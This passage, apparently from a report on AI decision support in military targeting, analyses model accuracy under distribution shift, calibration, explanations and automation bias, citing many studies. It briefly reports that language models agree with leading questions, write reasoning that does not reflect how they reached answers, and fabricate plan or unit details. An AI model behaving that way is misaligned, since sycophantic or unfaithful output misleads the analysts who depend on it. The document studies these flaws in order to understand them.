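There seems to be no comparable public figure for the models in use in 2026. The closest is a statement from NGA, which took over Maven's imagery work in January 2023. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists, among the objectives Maven has helped commands with, improving its models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". It gives no numbers and doesn't make clear whether this is a result or an aim. Manson reports that in the Pacific, where the US began a large effort in 2023 to collect images of Chinese ships, the models can now sometimes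 recognize a Chinese destroyer, but accuracy is still below what anyone wants. On a boat with a single camera, she says, a drop of sea spray can interrupt the tracking. She adds in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that the attempt to move Maven's algorithms onto drones has partly failed, in part because drones are so varied and suppliers deliver late.

Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told Livingstone in March 2026 that automatic targeting catches "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. This is a manufacturer's estimate for drones, which have smaller cameras and computers than those Maven draws on. Matviyuk said the technology does work in large offensives against targets that aren't hidden. Livingstone suggests that Iran's fixed military sites may fit that description, in which case a model could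 perform well there and badly in Ukraine during the same month.

### What a fall in accuracy does to a list of alerts

An analyst cannot tell from these percentages alone how likely a given alert is to be real, because that also depends on the *base rate*, the share of objects in view that really are targets. Suppose a model scans 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers. In familiar conditions it detects 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other vehicles. When conditions change, it detects only 60 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 15 per cent of the other vehicles.

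| | Familiar conditions | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers flagged, out of 100 | 90 | 60 |
| Other vehicles flagged, out of 9,900 | 495 | 1,485 |
| Total alerts | 585 | 1,545 |
| Share of alerts that are launchers | 15% | 4% |
| Share of all vehicles sorted correctly | 95% | 85% |

Even in good conditions, about 17 in 20 alerts are wrong because lorries far outnumber launchers. After the shift, 24 in 25 are wrong. The overall accuracy in the bottom row barely reflects this. It falls only from 95 to 85 per cent, and a program that never flagged anything would score 99 per cent.

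In general, if *p* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When targets are rare, the false alarm rate matters more than the detection rate. In the example, 11 per cent of alerts would still have been real if only the detection rate had fallen, but only 6 per cent if only the false alarm rate had risen. Published figures for military models mostly describe something like the detection rate, but commanders need the false alarm rate at least as much.

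An analyst's review helps, but the same quality of review produces a less accurate list after the shift. Suppose the analyst keeps every real launcher and rejects 95 of every 100 false alarms. In familiar conditions, the commander receives a list of 90 launchers and about 25 other vehicles. After the shift, the list has 60 launchers and about 74 other vehicles, so most of it is wrong. The analyst also has nearly three times as many alerts to review. In May 2025, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of NGA, said Army leaders wanted Maven to help units make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets (Breaking Defense, 2025), which is 3.6 seconds per decision for the unit as a whole.

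A larger share of alerts are real if the force searches where targets are common. If other intelligence has already pointed to a missile base where one vehicle in ten is a launcher, 67 per cent of alerts are real in familiar conditions and 31 per cent after the shift. Manson has heard a version of this argument about autonomous weapons in a war at sea. It holds that if commercial ships have had time to leave an area, nearly everything still there is hostile, so a model that can only detect that something is there may be good enough. The arithmetic is sound, but the argument fails if the commercial ships have not left, and the model can't detect that because it is assumed not to distinguish one ship from another.

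### When the target is a person

Software that scores people has all these problems, and it also has to infer whether someone belongs to an armed group, which no picture shows. The model relies on *proxies*, observable features that tend to go with membership, such as whom a person calls, where their phone is at night, and which addresses they visit. A fighter's brother, doctor and landlord may share many of those features. Viveros Álvarez's example of a person who merely attended the same school as a commander is an error of this kind.

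The labels used to train membership models are also doubtful. A launcher marked in a training photograph is plainly there, but a list of known members contains only the people whom intelligence officers had already identified, by whatever methods they used at the time. If those officers mostly found members who used mobile phones carelessly, the model will learn to find careless phone users. If they wrongly listed some police officers or charity workers, the model may give other police officers and charity workers high scores. Testing the model against the same list will not reveal the mistake, because 90 per cent accuracy then means only that the model agrees with the list nine times in ten.

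War also changes what the proxies indicate. Families flee and crowd into one flat, people borrow each other's phones, and someone who moves house every few nights may be a commander in hiding or a father looking for somewhere safe. CSET notes that human behaviour varies between populations, so a pattern that holds in one city may not hold in the next. CSET thinks traditional intelligence methods can be more valuable where data are scarce, because they draw on a richer understanding of context.

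A low base rate also means that many of the people flagged will be false positives. In a city of 100,000 adults with 2,000 members, a model that finds 90 per cent of members and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else would flag 6,700 people, 4,900 of them wrongly.

### Fluent answers and leading questions

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, given the question and any documents supplied with it. Where the training text was plentiful, the likely wording is usually also true. When the training text has little or nothing on a subject, such as an obscure air defence brigade or last night's events, the model can still choose likely words, so its answer reads as smoothly as any other. That answer may include an invented unit number, grid reference and reason. Supplying the actual reports helps, though the model may still merge two units with similar names or give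 a date that no report contains.

Plans can fail in the same way. In DASH-2, a 2025 US Air Force exercise, human staff and AI tools planned how to strike a set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. Major General Robert Claude said the staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the tools produced ten in "roughly eight seconds". Not all ten would have worked, according to ThreatBeat's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, a summary of reporting by Breaking Defense. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* also reports invented content in the service's targeting tests. The tools in DASH-2 may not all have been language models, but an unworkable plan that looks workable creates the same difficulty for the planner. If each plan takes five minutes to check, ten take 50 minutes, about three times as long as the staff needed to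 write their own.

The answer can also depend on how the user phrases the question. An analyst might ask, "Which of these sites is the brigade's new headquarters?" or "Do any of these reports show that the headquarters has moved?" The first question assumes that the headquarters has moved and that the new site is on the list. A model that tends to agree with its user may name a site in response, even if it would have answered no to the second question. Manson told Bateman that models tend to agree with the questioner, and that several studies have found they lean towards escalation. The tendency to agree matters in targeting because an officer often comes to the tool with a suspicion in mind.

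An analyst can ask the same question in several ways and treat conflicting answers as a warning. Matching answers are weaker evidence, since the same gap in the training text may affect all of them. A similar safeguard that Manson mentions, in which the model checks its answer before giving it, has the same weakness. The Air Force official Luke Cropsey told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*) that he prefers narrow uses, for which operators still have "a fairly good intuition" of what the result should look like. A logistics officer, for example, would notice a fuel estimate that was ten times too high.

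Many recent language models also accept images, but those that handle text well may still handle aerial photographs badly. Fang and colleagues asked several of these models, without training them further, whether an aerial photograph contained a car and where it was. Versions of Google's Gemini and two other models did poorly, probably because such pictures were scarce in their training data. Those versions date from mid-2025 or earlier, and current versions may do much better.

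### How far retraining closes the gap

Pierson treats brittleness mainly as a problem of the 1980s and 1990s, and argues that computer vision is now mature but US institutions won't adopt it. Good evidence supports part of this view, since retraining can improve a model that performs badly in snow. When Maven's models failed in Ukraine, US staff collected satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and had suppliers retrain the algorithms overnight, according to Bateman and Manson. Detection scores began to recover.

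Newer methods also need fewer real pictures. Stein and colleagues used image-editing software to add artificial camouflage to their ordinary vehicle photographs, then retrained the detector on the edited images. The detector's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when it misses or mislabels vehicles, rose by 20.1 points on real foliage and 14.4 on real netting. Plain black bars over the vehicles helped less, which suggests that realistic camouflage mattered. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) describes a related method, which prompts an image generator for snow, dust storms, night vision and blurred surveillance footage. Fang and colleagues' method needs only a note of whether each photograph from the new region contains a vehicle, which is much quicker to produce than a box around each vehicle.

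In the same experiments, Stein and colleagues gained only 4.4 points for multi-spectral camouflage, and only after further training the image editor on 14 pairs of pictures. General image software has been trained on many pictures of branches but very few of multi-spectral covers. By the same logic, artificial images should help least against a cover the enemy has just invented, because nobody knows what the images should show.

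Broader training does not remove the problem either. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) examines CLIP, a model trained on pictures paired with text. Earlier studies had found that CLIP withstands some shifts better than older models but still degrades significantly when someone alters the images in targeted ways. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) cites recent benchmarks in which even large models built for a particular field were robust to some shifts but not others.

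Pierson's paper calls only two functions proven, detecting change across wide areas and tracking objects over time. Both mainly show an analyst where to look. Targeting needs finer distinctions, such as between a T-72 tank and a T-90, and Pierson says the labels for these are hard to obtain and keep current. Secrecy rules often keep developers from the images they need for retraining, and approval procedures freeze a model while the enemy adapts.

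To measure how much of the gap remains, NGA could run the models now in use, without retraining, on images from a region and season absent from their training data. Analysts would label the same images under the same time limit. The agency would then publish detection and false alarm rates for both, by target type and with and without camouflage, and record how many days of retraining the models needed to regain their earlier scores. To test language models, it could ask questions with known answers in several wordings and count the fabricated answers and those that change with the wording. A report carried by The Republic of Agora (2025) found only limited work, in the Pentagon or elsewhere, to systematically identify and understand such errors.

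NGA has at least begun to assess models. SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026) reports that the agency ran an accreditation campaign for computer vision models until 21 July 2026, and quotes its deputy director, Brett Markham, as saying that it "neither has the time nor the expertise" to build frontier models from scratch. An agency that buys its models from industry needs such assessments to know how well they perform.

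The recovery time may be the most important of these numbers. Poor accuracy at the start of a campaign in a new theatre is manageable if it lasts only a day or two, but if recovery takes two weeks, much of the bombing may already be over. In Iran, by Manson's count, US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 6,000 in the first ten days.

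## Whether users can tell when the advice is wrong

A force can retrain a failing model only after someone notices that it is failing. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) observe in *What is Human in Judgment?* that AI errors now often take the form of plausible but false outputs, which are harder to notice than absurd ones. An analyst who can't recognize an error on sight needs some other clue, such as a confidence score, an explanation or a second source.

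### Where the opacity comes from

Part of the difficulty is that even a model's developers can't state the rule it has learned. The origin and age of the data can also be hidden. In principle the fix is simple, since a date and a source beside each map symbol would give the analyst most of the information that matters. Tracing the data gets harder as platforms take in more of it. CSIS describes a Palantir example from March 2026 in which detections from an outside AI system flowed into Maven, where language-model assistants could analyse them. An officer who reads the assistant's answer may not know which company's model made the detection, or whether its 80 per cent confidence score means the same as another supplier's.

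Secrecy adds to both problems. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, argues that dependence on vendors makes it hard for the military to inspect proprietary targeting algorithms for biases that lead them to misidentify civilians. Its example of a "black box" is a 2025 Army warning about a communications system by Palantir and Anduril. That warning concerned who could access the data, not the accuracy of any model, and the Army has apparently mitigated the problem. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls the combination of state secrecy and unexplainable algorithms a "double black box", and Lawfare's review of her book says she shows how it impedes accountability in practice. Outside researchers are worse off than users. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) admit in *Stop Saying "AI"* that discussing some military systems takes "educated guesswork".

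An article in War on the Rocks (2025) proposes that vendors keep their systems closed to the general market but let trusted government partners audit them. This would deal with commercial secrecy, but the auditors would still be examining a model whose rule nobody can state.

### What a confidence score measures

A typical classifier calculates a raw value for each possible label, then converts these values into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. It reports the highest as its confidence score. The scores cover only the labels on the list, so if the list contains only launchers, tanks and lorries, the classifier has to assign a combine harvester to one of them, and may label it a launcher with a score of 0.9.

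Vendors offer users little help in reading such scores. The satellite company Planet, in *How do I interpret the score surfaced in object-detection-based Analytic Feeds?*, tells customers that the score indicates how likely a detection is to be real and ranges from 0.3 to 1. The feed presumably drops detections that score below 0.3, so customers never see them. The guidance does not include how often detections with a given score are correct.

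To find that out, testers check the model's calibration, the agreement between its confidence and its accuracy. They sort its outputs into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share that were correct. The usual summary, which *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) sets out, is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE:

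ECE = Σ (*n* / *N*) × |accuracy − confidence|

Here *n* is the number of outputs in a bin, *N* is the total number of outputs, and the sum runs over all the bins. Suppose a model marks 100 objects in the desert as launchers, and later another 100 in a northern forest, with the same spread of scores.

| Average confidence in the bin | Detections | Correct in the desert | Correct in the forest |
|---|---|---|---|
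| 55% | 20 | 10 (50%) | 4 (20%) |
| 75% | 30 | 21 (70%) | 9 (30%) |
| 95% | 50 | 47 (94%) | 25 (50%) |

In the desert, the gaps are 5, 5 and 1 percentage points, and the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.03. In the forest, the gaps are 35, 45 and 45 points, and the ECE is 0.43. The analyst sees the same scores in both places, averaging 81 per cent, but the share of correct detections falls from 78 per cent in the desert to 38 per cent in the forest.

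Engineers can often repair poor calibration on test data. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw values by a constant, chosen so that the scores match its accuracy on a set of pictures with known answers. A constant chosen using only pictures of desert carries no information about forests. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research in which calibration got worse when the data shifted, even where accuracy partly held up, and other research in which confidence-based estimates of accuracy also got worse. A commander therefore can't average a model's scores to find out how well it is doing in a new theatre. The Air Force program with 90 per cent confidence and about 25 per cent accuracy fits this pattern.

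Calibration can fail when targets are rarer in the field than in the test set, even if the pictures look the same. Suppose half the vehicles in the test set are launchers, and a certain score turns up nine times as often for launchers as for other vehicles. A calibrated model will report a 90 per cent chance that a vehicle with that score is a launcher. If only one vehicle in a hundred is a launcher in the field, 99 other vehicles will get that score for every 9 launchers that do, so the detection will be right about 8 per cent of the time. Engineers can correct for this if they know how common launchers are in the field, but in wartime the commander is often still trying to find that out.

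Better training narrows the gap. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* also cites evidence that larger models trained on more data tend to be better calibrated on unfamiliar inputs. The method in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) produced lower calibration error than most competing methods on progressively degraded photographs. It also improved calibration in a language model tested on different questions from those it was trained on. *CALIBER* (2026) reports similar gains for language models on unfamiliar questions, but concludes that calibration on such questions remains difficult.

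Even perfect calibration may not help an analyst find the errors. If the model gave every desert detection a score of 78 per cent, and 78 per cent of them were right, its ECE would be zero, but the scores would not distinguish the 22 wrong boxes in every 100 from the 78 right ones. In *CALIBER*'s tests, some rival methods were slightly better at predicting which answers would fail, although their calibration was worse. Those methods may be more useful to an analyst who has to decide which boxes to check.

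### Software that declines to answer

A developer can also let the software *abstain*, which means withholding advice that is likely to be wrong. In the example above, a rule that hid every detection in the two lower bins would raise the share of displayed detections that are correct in the desert from 78 to 94 per cent, but it would also hide 31 real launchers. In the forest, the same rule would hide 13 real launchers, and only half of the remaining detections would be correct.

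Other methods ignore the score and test whether the image differs from the training data. A program can compare the model's internal description of a new image with those of the training images and issue a warning if the distance is too large. This may catch snow or an unfamiliar sensor. It won't reliably catch a good decoy, which is made to look like a launcher, and it doesn't detect an outdated database entry, because the building in the photograph may look ordinary. In a new theatre, the warning may also appear for almost every image, and busy staff may then switch it off.

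The display can also hide uncertainty. If the software leaves a doubtful object off the map to avoid a false alarm, the analyst can't tell an empty field from one the model couldn't interpret, and this will cause errors of omission.

Abstention also changes how people treat the advice they do get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had participants make personal finance decisions with an AI adviser that either always gave advice or sometimes withheld it. The researchers chose the withheld cases at random, so the remaining advice was no better than before. Participants who considered themselves experts still accepted more of it, while the others tended to accept less. The self-described experts were apparently relieved to have fewer recommendations to weigh against their own judgement. Their greater acceptance did no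 harm because all the advice in the study was sound. In a targeting cell, greater acceptance would be warranted only if the abstentions removed errors, and after a distribution shift they may remove few.

Users also need to be able to abstain, because positive identification sometimes requires an analyst to report that nobody can tell what an object is. In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants with access to AI advice almost never said "I don't know", even though the advice was usually wrong. They answered more questions, got more of them wrong and felt more confident than people without the AI. Rewards for accuracy made them somewhat more willing to abstain, but they still did so far less often than people without the AI. The experiments did not involve targeting decisions, and a trained analyst who must justify an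 identification to a superior may be more careful.

### Heat maps, source lists and written reasons

A *heat map* colours the parts of an image that most affected the model's output. If the colour falls on the snow behind a vehicle, the analyst has good reason to doubt the label. Colour on the vehicle is harder to interpret, since the model may have relied on the right part of the image and still mislabelled it. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surgeons rated heat maps the least effective kind of display overall. One complained, "you know it is looking there but not whether it's confident".

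Medical imaging provides useful evidence because, as in targeting, trained people judge images with a model's help. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) tested 40 radiographers and 54 students with a model that had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the study's 21 clinical examinations. Participants judged each X-ray, then saw a heat map, and later the model's diagnosis with a percentage confidence. The feedback generally improved their accuracy, but not when the model was wrong. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study of mammography, radiologists often consulted the heat map before the suggestion. Even so, they diagnosed correctly 78 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct, and incorrectly 72 per cent of the time when it was incorrect.

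A system that fuses several sources can instead show what each source contributed. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* with 240 people who judged whether used cars were overpriced. All of them received advice from an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time, and some also saw its separate assessments of the photographs and the technical specifications. Those who saw the assessments followed correct advice more often than the others (75 per cent of the time against 70) but overrode wrong advice less often (36 per cent against 42). The change came from cases in which the two assessments agreed, where participants who saw the agreement overrode 25 per cent of the wrong advice and the others overrode 37.5 per cent. Seeing the assessments conflict made no difference.

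The researchers designed the study so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right. In real systems, agreement is usually some evidence that advice is right, so the participants' instinct to trust it was reasonable. But that instinct would mislead a targeting cell if an image label and a database entry agreed only because an analyst had once copied one from the other.

Some participants also got written explanations, which made them follow correct advice more often but had no clear effect on how often they overrode wrong advice. With both additions, the share of correct decisions rose from 62 to 67 per cent. Agreeing with the AI every time would have given 75 per cent, so almost anything that made people agree more would have raised their score. If people followed correct advice and overrode wrong advice at the same rates with an AI that was right only 25 per cent of the time,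 the two additions would lower their accuracy from about 50 to 46 per cent. On the same assumption, the additions help only when the AI is right more than about 47 per cent of the time. A display that improves decisions in familiar conditions could therefore make them worse after a severe shift in conditions.

Larger studies have had similar results. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled the results of 27 articles. People did better with explained AI advice than with no help, but in comparisons covering 7,706 participants, they did only slightly better with explanations than with the advice alone. The type of explanation made no significant difference, whether it highlighted important inputs, showed similar cases or described what would have changed the result. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains.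 Haag's averages don't separate right advice from wrong, but *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 people in which explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's decisions, even incorrect ones.

Expertise gives some protection against wrong advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave only a label and the label was wrong, experienced tutors erred in 66 per cent of cases, compared with 76 per cent for lay participants. Wrong suggestions misled people whether they came as labels, written reasoning or highlighted text.

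### Do a language model's reasons reflect how it reached the answer?

Many language models write out reasoning steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines this as a condition that information in the question should reach the answer through the written steps, without bypassing them.

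Researchers add a misleading hint to a question to look for shortcuts in a model's reasoning. If the answer changes to match the hint, but the hint doesn't appear in the model's written steps, those steps have left out something that affected the answer. In a targeting cell, the hint might be an officer's remark that the enemy headquarters has surely moved to a school. The model's output might then identify the school as the headquarters and list only the traffic at its gate as evidence.

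*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews several studies in which models frequently gave reasoning that did not reflect how they reached their answers. It also cites work in which models kept writing out reasoning long after they had settled on an answer, but other findings it cites suggest that the reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) likewise treats faithfulness as varying with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. An officer might therefore put more weight on the written steps of a long fuel calculation than on the reasons given for a quick judgement about a photograph.

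Users can run a rough check themselves. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) notes that if a step can be replaced by its opposite without changing the answer, the step was irrelevant. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a related test, in which the user changes the factor the model called decisive and compares the new answer with what the stated reasoning implies. For example, if a model cites traffic at the gate as its reason for naming a school, an analyst could delete the traffic reports and ask again. If the model still names the school, the traffic was probably not the reason.

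A model's explanation can be faithful, meaning that it accurately reports how the model reached its answer, even if the model picked the wrong building. For example, it may correctly state that the model relied on an eight-year-old record, but that record may be out of date. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between faithfulness and correct answers across models and sets of questions. However, answers that depended on something other than the appropriate reasoning steps tended to be more uncertain, so a lack of faithfulness may be a useful warning sign.

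### Explanation or independent evidence

*Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes two ways designers can try to reduce over-trust, by helping users understand the system or by getting them to examine the evidence for themselves. Explanations are most clearly useful when they expose a gross error, as when a heat map centres on a patch of snow. They also help developers find faults before anyone uses the software. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, grants these benefits but argues that a soldier mainly needs to know when a system will work and when it won't, which training can teach without explaining why. Wood also fears that explanations could become a "check box", so that forces put less effort into building strong teams of people and machines. The War on the Rocks article favours openness but concedes that explanations of object detection often degrade when the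 data change, which is when a targeting cell would need them most.

The case for independent evidence is that an explanation of how the software reached its advice adds no facts about the target. Mishra and colleagues offer this as a likely reason for their own result, since their explanations told buyers nothing new about the car. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) takes a position between the two, arguing that an explanation helps to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. A reader can quickly check a program's answer about Einstein's birthplace if the program highlights a passage in a trusted source. But if a program labels a film review as positive and highlights a sentence praising the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest of the review to check the label.

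By this standard, the most useful explanation for targeting is a list of dated source records that the analyst can open, because it leads to evidence outside the model, which a heat map or a fluent paragraph usually doesn't. Direct observation may protect people from wrong advice in a similar way. In simulated shoot-or-don't-shoot decisions, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, found that on-screen AI labels made no significant difference in simple scenes where participants trusted their own eyes. An officer who works from a summary of fused reports can't observe the scene directly.

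Most of the evidence on whether users can tell when advice is wrong comes from studies of medicine and car pricing and from experiments with online volunteers. A direct test would give trained targeting analysts the same recommendations and the same time per case. One group would see the recommendations alone, another would see them with a heat map or written rationale, and a third would see them with a new image from another sensor or the dated records behind them. Many of the recommendations would be wrong because of snow, decoys or outdated records. Analysts would record their own judgement of each case before seeing the software's.

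The measure should follow the definition quoted in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which is people's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Testers would therefore count separately how often analysts accept correct advice and how often they reject incorrect advice. If analysts with explanations rejected more of the incorrect advice without also rejecting more of the correct advice, the explanations would be worth displaying. If only those with the second image or the records did so, money and time should go to collecting and checking evidence, even though that takes longer than reading an explanation.

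## Whether operators trust the advice too much

An analyst who could recognize a wrong recommendation will still pass it on if she doesn't look at it closely. Psychologists have studied such lapses since the 1990s, often in aviation. Experiments on military decisions are newer, and their results at first seem to conflict. In one, people usually abandoned their own judgement when a robot disagreed with them, even though its advice was random. In another, cadets almost entirely ignored the software's labels. In a third, Israeli military personnel trusted human intelligence officers more than the software.

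### Why people stop checking

Laziness is one explanation, since the mind saves effort wherever it can (psychologists call it a "cognitive miser"). But a conscientious crew will also check a reliable system less, because checks rarely find errors. Suppose a check takes ten minutes and catches 8 errors in 10. If 20 in 100 recommendations are wrong, the crew spends about an hour checking for each error it finds. If only 2 in 100 are wrong, it spends more than ten hours. In general, the checking time per error found is *c* / (*e* × *k*), where *c* is the length of a check, *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong and *k* is the share of errors that a check catches.

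The crew also learns the error rate by checking. If it snows and 30 in 100 recommendations are now wrong, the time needed to find an error drops to about 40 minutes. Checking is well worth doing again, but a crew that has stopped checking cannot know this.

*The Development of Overtrust* describes a civilian experiment built on the same trade-off. Participants imagined that they were on holiday and had left a robot to feed their cat. They could phone home to check on it, but would miss a jungle trip if they did. The robot fed the cat successfully several times and then failed, and the researchers classed anyone who skipped the call at that point as over-trusting. In a targeting cell, an operator who spends ten minutes checking the system's advice has less time for the next forty alerts in the queue, and time pressure makes that sacrifice greater.

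Responsibility can also influence whether an officer follows the advice. An officer who follows mistaken advice from an approved system shares the blame with whoever approved it, but one who wrongly overrides the system has no such protection. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues call this sharing of blame *moral buffering*. Fear of blame may have the opposite effect when the advice is to attack, because wrongly rejecting a strike could draw less blame than wrongly approving one. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people judged harmful inaction less severely than harmful action, even when the outcomes were the same.

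Operators can make errors of omission without deferring to the system's advice. A crew that waits for alerts may never examine the part of the picture that has none. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, describes a similar problem higher up the chain of command, where AI determines which options reach a commander before the commander has weighed any alternatives. The commander can still reject a target on the screen, but can't choose one that the system didn't display.

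### Why better software can make its errors harder to catch

If people check less as a system improves, they will catch a smaller share of the errors that remain. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. That comparison concerns steadiness as well as accuracy, because an aid that sometimes fails visibly gives its users a reason to stay alert that a steady one does not.

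Suppose an old system makes 200 errors in 1,000 recommendations, and its users, who distrust it, check 90 per cent of its output. If every check of a wrong recommendation finds the error, 20 errors get through. A new system makes only 40 errors in 1,000, but its users check 40 per cent of its output, so 24 get through. The better model saves its users time but does not reduce the number of wrong targets. If camouflage then raises the new system's errors to 300 in 1,000 and its users still check 40 per cent, 180 get through.

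Accuracy is still worth having. A system with 10 errors in 1,000 would do better than either of these even if nobody checked it. More errors get through only if the share of recommendations that nobody checks grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. In the example, the unchecked share grew sixfold, from 10 to 60 per cent, while the error rate fell by a factor of five. The danger is that operators who have got used to not checking a good system may carry on that way when conditions change, which is also when its accuracy is likely to fall.

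### Civilians and cadets identifying aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task. The researchers surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants judged whether each of ten partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. They gave an answer, received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change their answer. In some rounds they received no advice. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested "under these conditions" or as still undergoing testing, and decided at random whether its advice was right.

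Overall, participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time after receiving advice. With AI advice, the rate depended on their "AI background", the researchers' index of knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. People at the bottom of the index changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with a little background and fell to 16 per cent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

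But the curve shows only how often people switched, and doesn't separate people who were misled from those who corrected a mistake. Participants got 53 per cent of the practice rounds right on average, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Someone who is more or less guessing has good reason to listen to a well-tested algorithm. The top of the curve is also based on few people, since three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on a 0-to-1 index.

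Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rather than introducing one rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased. Those with more background seem to have been better at judging when to follow the advice, which is closer to warranted reliance than a low rate of switching would be.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Their main analysis used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could still check the aircraft against a guide. They counted switching to wrong advice as automation bias and failing to switch to right advice as algorithm aversion.

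| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not switch to right advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Predicted rate of following wrong advice, counting only rounds with wrong advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The last row comes from a regression, a statistical model that adjusts for differences in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Its rates are about twice as high as those in the second row because they count only the rounds in which the advice was wrong, about half of the total. Dividing the 143 civilian errors by half of the 1,592 rounds gives 18 per cent, and dividing the cadets' 20 by half of 516 gives 8 per cent. The higher figures are the relevant ones for a commander who wants to know what happens when the software errs.

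The same arithmetic casts doubt on the figures for aversion. If the advice was right in about half of the rounds, civilians "rejected" it in 718 of roughly 800, or 90 per cent, and cadets in almost the same share. Distrust of the algorithm is unlikely to explain so high a rate. More likely, the count includes rounds in which a person's first answer was already correct and there was nothing to change. In that case the figures don't support the findings that aversion was far more common than bias and that cadets and civilians were equally averse. A true rate would count only the rounds in which a person began with the wrong answer and the advice was right. Even then, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, someone who keeps a first answer may be confident in it and have no particular opinion of the software.

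The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm made no significant difference to the cadets. A careful officer ought to give more weight to a well-tested adviser, provided that the description is true. But an officer in a new theatre may have only an assurance that the model passed its tests, even though those tests took place somewhere else.

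### Random advice in a simulated drone war

The most alarming figures come from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw eight greyscale images for about two-thirds of a second each. Four carried an enemy symbol and four a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, but didn't tell them that the robot's agreement was random or, at any point in the 12 rounds, who had been right.

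| | In the laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's manner made little difference. In the online version, participants changed their answer in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1 per cent with a plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box. When the robot agreed, participants who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right.

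Whether the participants were foolish is less clear. Suppose an operator answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability *p*, the software does so with probability *q*, and their mistakes are unrelated. When the two disagree, the chance that the software is right is

*q*(1 − *p*) / [*q*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *q*)]

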